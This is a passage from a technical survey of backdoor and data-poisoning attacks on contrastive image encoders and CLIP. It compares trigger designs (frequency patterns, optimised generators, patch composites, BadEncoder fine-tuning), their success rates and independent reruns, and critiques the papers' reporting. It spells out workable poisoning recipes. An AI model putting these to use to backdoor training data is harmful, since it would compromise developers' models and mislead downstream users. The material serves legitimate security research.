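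The poisoning rate had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% increased the attack's success rate with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 by 61 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a poisoning rate of 0.1% gave a success rate of 12%, compared with 1% by chance.

CTRL can also reduce accuracy on triggered images when the final classifier has different classes from the pretraining data. Li and colleagues pretrained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and then trained a classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones. When the target class was missing from the final task, triggered images tended to be classified as related classes, such as "bus" or "train" when the target was "truck".

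### What blur does to the pattern

Li and colleagues did not include Gaussian blur in their augmentations, although it is part of the standard SimCLR recipe. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the peaks and troughs of closely spaced waves largely cancel. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces a wave that repeats every 4.3 pixels to about a third of its amplitude, and one that repeats every 2.1 pixels to 1%.

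Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100. When the victim added blur to the other augmentations, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, which is chance with 100 classes. The encoder's accuracy on clean images fell only from 73.7% to 71.0%, so a victim would have little reason to leave blur out.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues, who proposed an attack that uses composite images, found the same weakness on CIFAR-10:

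| Method | CTRL, victim uses blur | CTRL, victim omits blur |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 22.0% | 81.1% |
| BYOL | 13.4% | 67.9% |
| SimSiam | 13.4% | 68.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The effect had the same direction and a similar size in both experiments, which different groups ran. CTRL's published success rates therefore apply to a victim who omits a common augmentation.

An earlier frequency trigger addressed this problem in its design. Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, compared the coefficients of images before and after common filters, including Gaussian blur, and kept only frequencies that the filters barely changed. Among these they chose the frequencies whose coefficients varied most from image to image. They then set each chosen coefficient to a fixed target value, slightly above its average, instead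 of adding a fixed amount:

$$
F'_n(u,v) = I_T(u,v) \quad \text{for each chosen frequency } (u,v)
$$

$F'_n$ is the new coefficient of image $n$ and $I_T$ is the target value. The further an image's coefficient is from the target, the more the image changes, so the visible pattern differs between images, whereas CTRL adds the same pattern to every image.

Yue and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR and MoCo v2. They report success rates above 90% when the final classifier sorted CIFAR-10 images, STL-10 images or traffic signs. The MoCo v2 result is notable because CTRL does worst against that method.

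The trigger is more visible than the paper's title suggests. Its reported average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, is 24.1 decibels on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a typical change of about 16 levels out of 255 per pixel. The frequencies that survive blur are mostly low and produce broad bands of change, so some visibility may be unavoidable. The later reruns of contrastive attacks tested CTRL but not this trigger, so its success rates have not been independently checked.

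### A trigger trained against a simulated victim

CTRL's frequencies are a reasonable guess at what contrastive pretraining will preserve. Bi-Level Trigger Optimization (BLTO), which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the guess with a search. A network called the generator, $g_\psi$ with weights $\psi$, receives an image and returns a slightly altered copy. No pixel may change by more than 8 levels out of 255. The attacker looks for weights that solve

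$$
\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; t_1,t_2\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[S\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\right]
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_b}\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}(x;\theta)
$$

Here $D$ is a clean dataset, $x_r$ is an image of the target class, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random augmentations from the set $\mathcal{T}$, and $S$ measures similarity. $D_b$ is the clean dataset with triggered target-class images added, and $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ is the contrastive loss.

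The inner problem, on the right, simulates the victim by training a stand-in encoder $f_\theta$ on the poisoned data. In the outer problem, on the left, the attacker keeps that encoder fixed and adjusts the generator until triggered images of any class have features close to those of clean target-class images, after both are randomly augmented. The attacker alternates between the two problems and regularly restarts the stand-in from scratch to avoid producing a pattern that works against only one encoder.

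The poisoned dataset contains only target-class images, as with the patch and CTRL. But the outer problem uses images of every class, so the generator also learns to overcome the features of classes such as dogs and buses. Chen and colleagues had blamed those features for making ordinary poisoning weak.

In the main experiments the stand-in used SimSiam, with a ResNet-18 for the small images and a ResNet-34 for ImageNet-100. At 1% poisoning, BLTO had these success rates against three kinds of victim:

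| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

The trigger worked at least as well against SimCLR and BYOL as against SimSiam on the two small datasets, even though the attacker had simulated only SimSiam. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about one point of the unpoisoned encoders' accuracy throughout.

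### Transfer to other networks and data

Sun and colleagues also varied the victim's network. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed between 86.8% and 93.4% across eight convolutional networks, including the ShuffleNet-V2 on which CTRL had reached only 38%. The hardest test in the paper used a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, with a trigger trained against a ResNet-34. The success rate was 82.7%, down from 96.5% on the ResNet-34 itself. The 14-point drop is modest for such a different kind of network, though the transformer was small, with a clean accuracy of 63%.

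Other tests of transfer are weaker than they look. In one, the victim trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and only the CIFAR-10 images carried the trigger. The attack's success rate rose to 99.4% when CIFAR-10 supplied 1% of the mixture, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that the attack works on unfamiliar data. But they kept the poisoning rate at 1% of the whole mixture, so the CIFAR-10 images in it must all have been triggered trucks. The encoder therefore saw no clean CIFAR-10 trucks, which makes the attacker's task easier.

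They also trained the final classifier on STL-10 after pretraining on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and got success rates of 87.6% to 96.2%. They describe the two datasets as having no overlap. The images may be different, but nine of the ten classes correspond, including the target class "truck", so this is a fair test of the attack on new photographs but not on new classes.

### Which parts of the optimisation matter

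An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Sun and colleagues did this for both levels of the optimisation on CIFAR-10:

| How the attacker made the trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both levels | 91.3% | 97.2% | 84.6% |
| Outer problem only | 72.0% | 60.1% | 17.4% |
| Inner problem only | 12.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

The BYOL figure in the first row should match the 94.8% in the main results but doesn't, so either the two come from different runs or at least one is wrong. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

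With only the inner problem, the attacker never adjusts the generator, and the success rate is barely above the 10% of an unpoisoned model, so a faint pattern over the whole image is not enough by itself. With only the outer problem, the attacker optimises the pattern without simulating the victim's training on poisoned data. This trigger worked fairly well against two methods but almost failed against SimSiam, so the simulation seems to improve the attack's reliability more than its strength.

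The method the attacker simulated also affected success. Simulating SimCLR instead of SimSiam gave success rates of 91.5% against SimCLR, 78.6% against BYOL and 87.6% against SimSiam. Simulating BYOL gave 72.0%, 76.4% and 74.1% against the same three methods. Simulating BYOL was the least effective choice even when the victim used BYOL, so some methods apparently make better stand-ins regardless of what the victim uses. The victim's batch size and learning rate made almost no difference, with success between 89% and 93% at every setting tried.

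Sun and colleagues also tested Narcissus, an attack from supervised learning that optimises a single pattern for all images. They allowed changes of up to 32 levels per pixel, four times BLTO's limit. Narcissus succeeded 73.0% of the time against SimCLR, 58.6% against BYOL and 3.5% against SimSiam. These rates are similar to those for the outer problem alone. They are consistent with the idea that an optimised pattern needs to account for the victim's training, but Narcissus also differs from BLTO in using the same pattern for every image, and the test does not separate the effects of these two differences.

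### Independent reruns

Chen and colleagues reran both attacks in 2025, and Dai and colleagues did so in 2026. Sun and colleagues had already rerun CTRL as a baseline. The table shows the resulting success rates for CTRL on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Original paper | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, with blur | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.3% | 32.2% | 22.0% | 97.9% |
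| BYOL | 61.9% | 23.9% | 13.4% | about 66% |
| SimSiam | 74.9% | 34.8% | 13.4% | 93.2% |
| MoCo v2 | not tested | not tested | 11.2% | about 10% |

Blur explains why Chen and colleagues got such low rates, since theirs rose to between 40% and 81% without it. Sun and colleagues also got low rates in their rerun, but their victims did not use blur in these tests. They attribute the difference from the original results to training code that produces more accurate encoders. The encoders of Dai and colleagues had accuracies of 75% to 85%, close to those in the original paper, and CTRL worked well on them. But accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because CTRL succeeded 85.7% of the time with BYOL on CIFAR-100 in the rerun by Sun and colleagues, double the original 42.3%, even though their encoder was again more accurate than the original.

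Dai and colleagues suggest that CTRL fails against MoCo v2 because that method's slowly updated second encoder responds less to fixed frequency patterns. Blur is another possible cause. MoCo v2 added blur to the original MoCo recipe, so a faithful implementation would include it even if the other three methods in the same rerun did not. When Chen and colleagues removed blur, CTRL succeeded 40% of the time against MoCo v2. That is far above chance but still the lowest rate among the four methods, so both explanations may be partly right.

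On ImageNet-100, CTRL scored between 0.1% and 4.7% for Chen and colleagues and near chance for Dai and colleagues. Image size may partly explain these low scores. If the attacker applies the transform to the whole picture and keeps the magnitude at 50, the added wave gets fainter as the image gets larger. It shifts the colours by up to 3.1 levels in a 32×32 image, 1.6 levels in the 64×64 images of the original paper and 0.4 levels in a 224×224 image. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers would erase most of a 0.4-level shift. Sun and colleagues nevertheless got 36% to 47% on ImageNet-100 without blur, so either they adjusted the trigger or the size of the shift is not decisive.

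BLTO did better, with success rates of 90.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 across all four methods in tests by Dai and colleagues. Their ImageNet-100 rates were about ten points lower and fluctuated considerably during training. Chen and colleagues got about 99% on CIFAR-10 but only 31.6% to 77.6% on ImageNet-100, far below the original 96% to 99.8%.

Much of that shortfall may come from the amount of poison. Chen and colleagues altered about 650 ImageNet-100 images (0.5%), or half of the target class, while the original experiments altered all 1,300. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.5% but the number of poisoned images as about 2,500, which would be 5% of the dataset. The 5% rate is probably correct, because it would also leave half the target class clean. If so, their CIFAR-10 attacks used five times as much poison as everyone else's.

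### Clean encoders that respond to the trigger

A backdoor is planted during training, so its trigger should have little effect on a clean encoder, meaning one trained without poisoned data. BLTO's outer problem does not guarantee this, because it rewards any change that moves an image's features towards the target class, including one that would also work on a clean encoder. A change that works on a clean encoder is an adversarial perturbation, and BLTO's generator follows published code for making perturbations that transfer between models.

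Chen and colleagues applied BLTO's trigger to images and classified them with clean encoders. On CIFAR-10, the clean encoders put 80% to 90% of the triggered images in the target class. The paper also lists BLTO's success rates corrected for this effect. The corrected values are consistent with subtracting the clean encoder's rate, so that rate can be recovered for each case.

| Dataset | Method | Poisoned encoder | Clean encoder (inferred) | Difference |
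|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 98.7% | 83.1% | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 99.4% | 90.3% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 99.1% | 81.4% | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 86.0% | 13.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 51.0% | 17.2% | 33.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 77.6% | 30.5% | 47.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 31.6% | 8.5% | 23.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 11.1% | 34.0 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker could get most of BLTO's effect without poisoning the training data. But the small differences between clean and poisoned encoders understate what poisoning adds. When a clean encoder already misclassifies 86% of triggered images, poisoning can add at most 14 points, and it added 13. On ImageNet-100, clean encoders misclassified far fewer triggered images, and poisoning accounts for more than half of the success rate with every method.

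The original paper's success rates of about 10% and 1% for unpoisoned encoders appear to contradict this finding, but they probably don't measure how clean encoders respond to BLTO. They match the shares of target-class images in the test sets, and an accurate classifier would produce about the same rates on images with no trigger.

Measurements by Dai and colleagues support the view that the trigger affects clean encoders. They recorded how much more alike the features of different images became when the images carried a trigger. BLTO's ImageNet-100 trigger raised the average cosine similarity by 0.11 to 0.24 on encoders trained on the poisoned dataset, and by 0.03 to 0.12 on encoders trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The ImageNet-100 versions of the patch and CTRL changed the clean encoders' similarity by about 0.005 at most. Higher similarity is weaker evidence than a count of misclassified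 images, because features can become more alike without moving towards the target class.

The effect on clean encoders also suggests another possible explanation for the similarity measurements that Sun and colleagues made during pretraining. They found that BLTO kept triggered images close to the target class while the patch and CTRL did not, and they credit BLTO's resistance to uniformity. But a trigger that makes any picture look like a truck to most encoders would produce a similar result, whether or not uniformity had weakened the other triggers. Their description of BLTO's pattern is consistent with this explanation. For the target "nautilus", a sea creature with tentacles, the generator drew tentacle-like shapes across the image.

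### The attacker's guess about augmentation

BLTO needs a list of augmentations to simulate, but the attacker does not know which ones the victim will use. Sun and colleagues simulated five: random crops, flips, colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. Their default victim used the first four. When the victim also used blur in a test on ImageNet-100, BLTO's success rate rose from 98.6% to 99.1%, while CTRL's fell sharply.

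This shows that BLTO can survive blur when the attacker has simulated it. The experiments do not include a victim who applies an augmentation missing from the simulation. The simplest such test would leave blur out of the simulation and add it to the victim's training. Without such a test, it is unclear whether BLTO finds patterns that are robust in general or only patterns that resist the simulated augmentations.

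Guessing the victim's augmentations is not very hard in practice, because most contrastive methods use similar, published recipes. An attacker can also include more augmentations than the victim is likely to use, as Sun and colleagues did with blur. Chen and colleagues suggest that augmentation is why BLTO does worse on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, but they did not vary the augmentation for BLTO, and the original blur test gives no sign of such a weakness.

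### Visibility and physical objects

Dai and colleagues compared triggered images with the originals using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. On CIFAR-10, CTRL and BLTO both scored 0.95, and the patch scored 0.88. On ImageNet-100, CTRL and the patch both scored 0.99, while BLTO scored 0.83. By this measure, BLTO's optimised trigger changes large photographs more than the patch does.

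The score is an average over the whole picture, so a small, obvious square changes it only slightly, even though a person looking through the images would probably notice the square first. The drop in BLTO's score still suggests that its pixel limit alone is not enough to call its trigger invisible, since a change of 8 levels can show up in smooth areas such as sky.

Whole-image triggers are also easily damaged when the attacker's file is compressed or resized. JPEG compression often stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, which would remove most of CTRL's faster wave, and resizing changes the spacing of both waves. Both steps are routine for photographs posted on the web, where the attacker expects the victim to collect them.

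A patch can be a physical object, like the Post-it note that misled the road-sign classifier of Gu and colleagues. To work as a physical trigger, CTRL would require a pixel-scale colour pattern over everything the camera sees. BLTO is even harder to use physically because its generator needs the finished image to compute the change. Neither paper reports a test with a physical object, and both attacks seem limited to situations where the attacker can edit an image file before the classifier receives it.

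## Attack trials that keep the patch and redesign the image

Other attacks keep the patch and change the images that carry it. In the original patch attack, both views of a poisoned image usually show the target object, so the encoder can match them without using the patch. The newer attacks build composite images in which one crop tends to show the patch and the other the target object.

### Joined images without a trigger

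Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) developed the basic technique for a different purpose in *PoisonedEncoder*. Their attacker wants the final classifier to misclassify particular clean images chosen in advance, such as one photograph of a stop sign. The attacker joins that photograph to an image of the target class and adds the combined image to the pretraining data. Random cropping often takes one view from each half, and the contrastive loss then pulls the features of the two halves together.

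This attack misleads the encoder only on the chosen inputs because the joined images contain no trigger. The encoder learns to place one stop sign near the target class, but it learns no pattern that the attacker could add to a picture of a dog or a bus. To plant a backdoor, the attacker must include something in the half without the target object that can later be stamped on any image.

### A patch beside a cut-out object

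*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack called CorruptEncoder. It cuts an object of the target class out of its photograph, pastes it onto an unrelated background and places the patch elsewhere on that background. If one view shows only the object and the other shows only the patch and some background, the loss pulls the patch's features towards the object's.

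The attacker needs only about three photographs of the target class, so it matters that the objects are cut out of them. Whole photographs would repeat the same few backgrounds, and the encoder could connect the patch to a lawn instead of the dog on it. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of *PoisonedEncoder* with a patch added, which does repeat the backgrounds. Its success rate ranged from 7% to 61% across four target classes.

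To find the best layout, they calculated how often random cropping produces the desired pair. For square crops with side $s$, the probability is

$$
p = \frac{1}{S}\int_{0}^{S} p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds
$$

Here $p_1(s)$ is the chance that a crop lies entirely inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ is the chance that a crop contains the whole patch and no part of the object. $S$ is the length of the composite's shorter side, and the formula treats all crop sizes up to $S$ as equally likely.

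If the object is on the left, it should touch the left edge, which leaves the widest possible area for crops that contain the patch. The patch should be in the centre of that area, where a crop around it can extend furthest before it reaches the object or the edge of the picture. The background should be no taller than the object, since extra height only adds crops that miss the object.

Zhang and colleagues found numerically that the best background width is about twice the object's. A narrower background leaves little room for crops that show the patch but not the object, while a wider one makes crops inside the object rare. For a square object and a patch a fifth as wide, their formula gives the desired pair, in either order, about 0.5% of the time when the background is one and a half times as wide as the object, still only 4.5% at twice the width, and 2.4% at three times.

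### CorruptEncoder's success rates

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes. They added 650 composites (0.5% of the data), each with a 40×40 patch of random coloured pixels and a scenery photograph as the background. They then trained final classifiers for four tasks: the same 100 classes, another 100 ImageNet classes, pet breeds and flowers. Each success rate is a mean over three trials with one target class.

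| Final task | Plain patch | PoisonedEncoder with a patch | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 classes | 5.5% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| Another 100 classes | 14.3% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 4.6% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1% | 44.4% | 89% |

The plain patch was far less effective, even though its attacker had up to 650 target-class photographs instead of three. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned encoder's. The success rate peaked when the background was twice as wide as the object, and a patch in the calculated position worked better than one placed at random, so the geometry seems to matter.

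The patch's colour and size also mattered. The coloured patch worked better than plain white and purple ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to it being rarer in the training data. Attack success was high only when the patch was larger than about 20×20 pixels.

With so few target-class photographs, the attack can also tie the patch to an object that the final classifier misclassifies. The CorruptEncoder+ variant uses some of the poisoned images to combine a reference photograph with other photographs of the target class, so that the encoder represents the reference object more like the rest of its class. With five extra photographs and 130 of the 650 poisoned images used for this, the success rate on pets rose from 72.1% to 93.6%. Using 390 of the poisoned images left too few for the patch, and the rate fell to 88.4%.

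### What Noisy Alignment aligns

CorruptEncoder places the patch on scenery during pretraining, but at test time the patch appears on a picture of something else, such as a panda, whose features can outweigh the patch. Noisy Alignment, the 2025 attack by Chen and colleagues, therefore puts the patch on photographs of other objects during pretraining. It treats the panda as "noise" and aligns the features of the patched panda photograph with those of a target-class photograph, called the reference image.

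Chen and colleagues took this aim from attacks in which the attacker controls training and adds a term to the loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\big(f(x_s\oplus p),\, f(x_r)\big)\right]
$$

Here $x_s$ is the photograph of the other object, $\oplus\, p$ means stamping the patch on it, and $x_r$ is the reference image. The term is smallest when the features of the patched panda and the reference image point in the same direction. To reach that minimum, the encoder must also discard whatever distinguishes the panda from the reference image.

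They then dropped the special term and used the ordinary contrastive loss on the same pairs, treating each pair as two views of one image. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 96.1% to 98.5% of the time across MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam and SimCLR. The standard loss can evidently plant a strong patch backdoor given suitable pairs. But an attacker who only contributes images cannot choose the pairs, so Noisy Alignment tries to produce them through random cropping.

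### The layout problem

Each Noisy Alignment composite contains a patched photograph and a reference image of equal size. Chen and colleagues look for the layout most likely to produce one view that contains the whole patch and stays inside the patched photograph, and a second view that stays inside the reference image and does not overlap the first.

In the best layout, the two photographs touch, nothing surrounds them, and the patch is in the centre of its photograph. The published proof approximates how often the views overlap, but this step is unnecessary because the other two conditions already place the two crops inside separate photographs, where they cannot overlap. A gap or margin only adds crops that satisfy neither condition.

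For square images, this is the same geometry that Zhang and colleagues found, so the estimate of one useful pair in 22 applies here too. The attacks differ mainly in what surrounds the patch and in how many target-class images they need. Noisy Alignment used about 650 reference images on ImageNet-100, compared with CorruptEncoder's three. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment's success levelled off at about 1,000 reference images and 200 photographs of other objects.

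Chen and colleagues placed the reference image at random on the left, right, top or bottom. Using only one arrangement raised the success rate with MoCo v2 from 84.8% to about 98%, but they kept the random placement because they expected it to generalise better.

### The reported gains

The table shows success rates on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images and a 50×50 patch.

| Method | Plain patch | CorruptEncoder+ | Noisy Alignment | Gain over plain patch |
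|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 55.1% | 84.8% | 33.9 points |
| BYOL | 70.2% | 20.4% | 71.4% | 1.2 points |
| SimSiam | 51.2% | 26.1% | 97.1% | 45.9 points |
| SimCLR | 33.9% | 42.1% | 64.8% | 30.9 points |

Chen and colleagues report an improvement of "1.2% to 45.9%" over the plain patch, measured in percentage points. In relative terms, the SimSiam rate rose by 90%. With BYOL, Noisy Alignment scored below BLTO's 77.6%, so its claim to the best result there depends on correcting that score for BLTO's effect on clean encoders. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment succeeded 72.6% to 85.6% of the time, 8 to 33 points more than the plain patch.

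Both baselines performed very differently than in the CorruptEncoder experiments. CorruptEncoder+ fell to between 20% and 55%, while the plain patch did much better than the 1% to 14% that Zhang and colleagues measured. Training length may have contributed to both changes, since Chen and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and Zhang and colleagues for 200 with MoCo v2. In the longer runs, CorruptEncoder reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. Chen and colleagues suspect that uniformity gradually weakens the association between the patch and the reference object. But the original attack still worked well after 200 epochs, so the target classes or other settings probably matter too.

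The plain patch did not always work better in supervised training. When Chen and colleagues trained a supervised network on the same patched images with true labels, the attack succeeded only 24.8% of the time on ImageNet-100, less than with any of the four contrastive methods. Li and colleagues had found a supervised rate of 84.2% on that dataset, but they patched every image in the target class, while Chen and colleagues patched only half. The difference fits the idea that a supervised network relies on the patch mostly when the whole class carries it. On CIFAR-10, though, the supervised rate was 80.9% with only half the class patched, so the share of patched images is not the only factor.

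### Larger patches and other triggers

Composite images also change the effect of patch size. Noisy Alignment had these success rates with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100:

| Patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.2% |
| 30×30 | 53.4% |
| 50×50 | 84.8% |
| 100×100 | 98.7% |
| 150×150 | 99.0% |

A 100×100 patch covers about 20% of an image at the usual 224×224, and a 150×150 patch covers about 45%. When Li and colleagues put patches of similar relative size directly on target-class images from CIFAR-10, the attack failed. In a composite, a large patch hides the panda and leaves the target object intact. This contrast suggests that large plain patches fail because they cover the object the encoder should associate with them, although the two experiments used different datasets and training settings.

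The composites also work without a patch. Replacing it with a pattern blended across the whole photograph of the other object raised Noisy Alignment's success rate from 82.3% to 88.2%. In a similar test of CorruptEncoder, Zhang and colleagues got 71.7% with a blended trigger and 89.9% with the patch. The better trigger seems to vary, but both work once the images yield the right pairs.

### Captions in place of reference images

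In image-text training, the attacker chooses both members of each pair, so a caption can replace the reference image. Chen and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on 50,000 captioned pictures, 250 of them poisoned. They give the poisoning rate as 0.05%, but 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5%. The attack's success rate was 100% when the patched pictures showed assorted objects and had captions for the target class, compared with 87.1% when the pictures came from the target class.

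This is essentially the attack of Carlini and Terzis, so it mainly confirms that putting the patch on other objects helps, rather than adding a new method. Composite images did not help here. When Chen and colleagues trained CLIP on the poisoned images designed for image-only training, the plain patch succeeded 99.9% of the time and the Noisy Alignment composites 91.3%.

False captions can still fail when the model has rarely seen the target class named in its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested Carlini and Terzis's method on 500,000 captioned pictures with 500 poisoned pairs. It succeeded at least 94% of the time for "street sign" and "ski mask" but almost never for "Rottweiler", "komondor" and "lorikeet", because the model had not learned to connect those names to pictures of the animals.

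Zhang and colleagues therefore used half their pairs to teach the model to connect pictures of the target object with captions naming it. The other half linked the patch to the same captions. Success rates for the three animals rose to 57.0%, 60.9% and 89.0%.

### Choosing images without labels

All these image-only attacks assume that the attacker can recognise the target class. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, consider an attacker who redistributes a specialised dataset, such as microscope images, but lacks the expertise to label it. This attacker can edit the images but has to find a group of them that are likely to share a class. The most common class in that group becomes the target.

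One option is to compute features with a pretrained encoder and sort the images into clusters. Wang and colleagues chose the smallest cluster that could supply the planned number of poisoned images, because smaller clusters tended to have a larger share of images from one class. This usually worked, but some clustering runs on CIFAR-10 produced clusters in which only about 20% of the images shared a class.

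Their other method, contrastive selection, avoids random starting points. For each image $x$, it takes the $M$ most similar images as a candidate group $P_x$ and the next $M$ as close outsiders $N_x$, where $M$ is the number of images to poison. It then calculates

$$
\ell(x) = \sum_{x^{+}\in P_x} f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+}) - \sum_{x'\in N_x} f(x)^{\top}f(x')
$$

and chooses the group with the highest score. A high score means that the images in the group resemble $x$ much more than the close outsiders do.

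The trigger was always a fixed patch at a random position, with sides one-sixth as long as the image's. The columns below all use 0.6% poisoning on ImageNet-100 and differ only in the choice of images. Barlow Twins is another method without negative pairs.

| Method | Random images | Clustering | Contrastive selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 1.2% | 40.3% | 74.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 50.4% |
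| BYOL | 6.5% | 23.7% | 72.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 0.9% | 19.8% | 73.9% |

The success rate is the share of triggered images assigned to whichever class receives the most of them. This measure could inflate only the random baseline's score, because for the other two methods that class was always the majority class of the poisoned images. Patching random images thus had almost no targeted effect, while the same patch on a consistent group of images worked well.

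About 21 of the 34 points between clustering and contrastive selection seem to come from the class each method found, and the rest from stray images in the groups or chance. The groups came from different classes and were 94.3% and 99.7% pure, respectively. When Wang and colleagues used the true labels to poison SimCLR through those same two classes, the patch succeeded 53.5% of the time for the class that clustering had found and 75.0% for the other. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, clustering did better, at 98.8% to 88.2%.

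The MoCo v2 result is also close to the 50.9% that Chen and colleagues got with a plain patch, and both groups trained for 300 epochs. Saha and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and averaged 9%, with no target above 30%. The longer training may have helped, but contrastive selection also favours tightly grouped classes, which may be easier targets.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attack on DINO, which more recent papers have not done. With contrastive selection, the plain patch succeeded 55.0% of the time, so DINO's mix of small and large crops does not by itself prevent the attack. However, the encoder was only 44.2% accurate on clean images, and if it was a ResNet-18 like those in the main experiments, the result may not carry over to large vision transformers.

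### Why a patch in one view can work here

The composite attacks aim for pairs with the patch in only one view, but such pairs had almost no effect in the MoCo v2 experiment by Saha and colleagues. Those pairs may have failed because both views still showed the bird, so the encoder could match them while ignoring the patch, though no experiment has tested this directly. In a composite, the patched view shows a panda and the other view shows a bird, so an encoder that ignores the patch has nothing to match.

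A simple calculation shows the difference. Treat the features of a patched view as the object's features plus $a$ times the patch's, rescaled to length one, and let $c$ be the similarity between the patch's features and the bird's. Assume that the panda's features are unrelated to both. The similarity of the two views is then

$$
\underbrace{\frac{1+ac}{\sqrt{1+a^2+2ac}}}_{\text{patched bird and clean bird}}
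\qquad\text{or}\qquad
\underbrace{\frac{ac}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}}_{\text{patched panda and clean bird}}
$$

If the encoder ignores the patch, $a$ is 0. The two bird views then match perfectly, while the panda and the bird have a similarity of 0. To match the panda with the bird, the encoder must give the patch more weight than the panda and represent the patch with birdlike features. With $a = 3$ and $c = 1$, the similarity reaches 0.95. The encoder could instead memorise each panda as a bird, as in *PoisonedEncoder*, but the patch is the only cue that hundreds of different photographs all share.

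The best support comes from the test in which Chen and colleagues fed such pairs directly to the contrastive loss. The patch was never in both views of a poisoned pair, and the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on ImageNet-100. In their appendix, they also argue that other information shared by the two views can become a shortcut and weaken the attack. That argument is about a slightly different case from the one-view experiment, because both views contain parts of both the patch and the reference image.

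Composites do not isolate the effect, because cropping also produces pairs with the patch in both views. Under the same assumptions as the layout estimate, about 5% of pairs show the whole patch in both, roughly as many as the desired pairs. Those pairs could help the encoder learn the patch, but they are probably not enough alone, since CorruptEncoder almost stops working when the victim takes both crops from nearly the same place.

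A direct test would repeat the one-view experiment and change only the object under the patch, keeping the number of patched images, the training settings and the target class the same. If the explanation is right, one-sided pairs should fail when the patch is on a bird and succeed when it is on a panda.

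## Experiments in which the attacker also trains the encoder

The composite attacks depend on random cropping to pair a patched view with a view of the target class. An attacker who controls training can create these pairs directly. Experiments with this stronger attacker show whether a self-supervised encoder can learn to respond to a patch trigger at all, but not whether poisoned images alone are enough to cause this.

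### How BadEncoder plants a patch

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) starts from a clean, already trained encoder. The attacker needs a set of unlabelled images $D$, called the shadow dataset, and at least one reference image $r$ from the target class.

The attacker then fine-tunes a copy $f'$ of the clean encoder $f$. With $p$ for the patch, $s$ for cosine similarity and a single reference image, the loss is

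$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x\oplus p),\,f'(r)\big)
\;-\;\lambda_1\, s\big(f'(r),\,f(r)\big)
\;-\;\frac{\lambda_2}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)
$$

The first term pulls the features of every patched image towards those of the reference image. The second keeps the reference image's features close to those the clean encoder produced, so that a later classifier will still recognise the image's class. The third does the same for unpatched images, which preserves the encoder's ordinary accuracy. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were both 1.

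Jia and colleagues used a 10×10 white square in the bottom right corner of 32×32 images as the trigger. They pretrained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, fine-tuned them for 200 epochs and trained classifiers for other datasets, including GTSRB (traffic signs) and SVHN (house numbers). The table gives the share of patched test images that the classifier put in the target class.

| Pretraining data | Final task | Clean encoder | BadEncoder |
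|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.5% | 99.1% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 98.5% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 46.1% | 97.6% |

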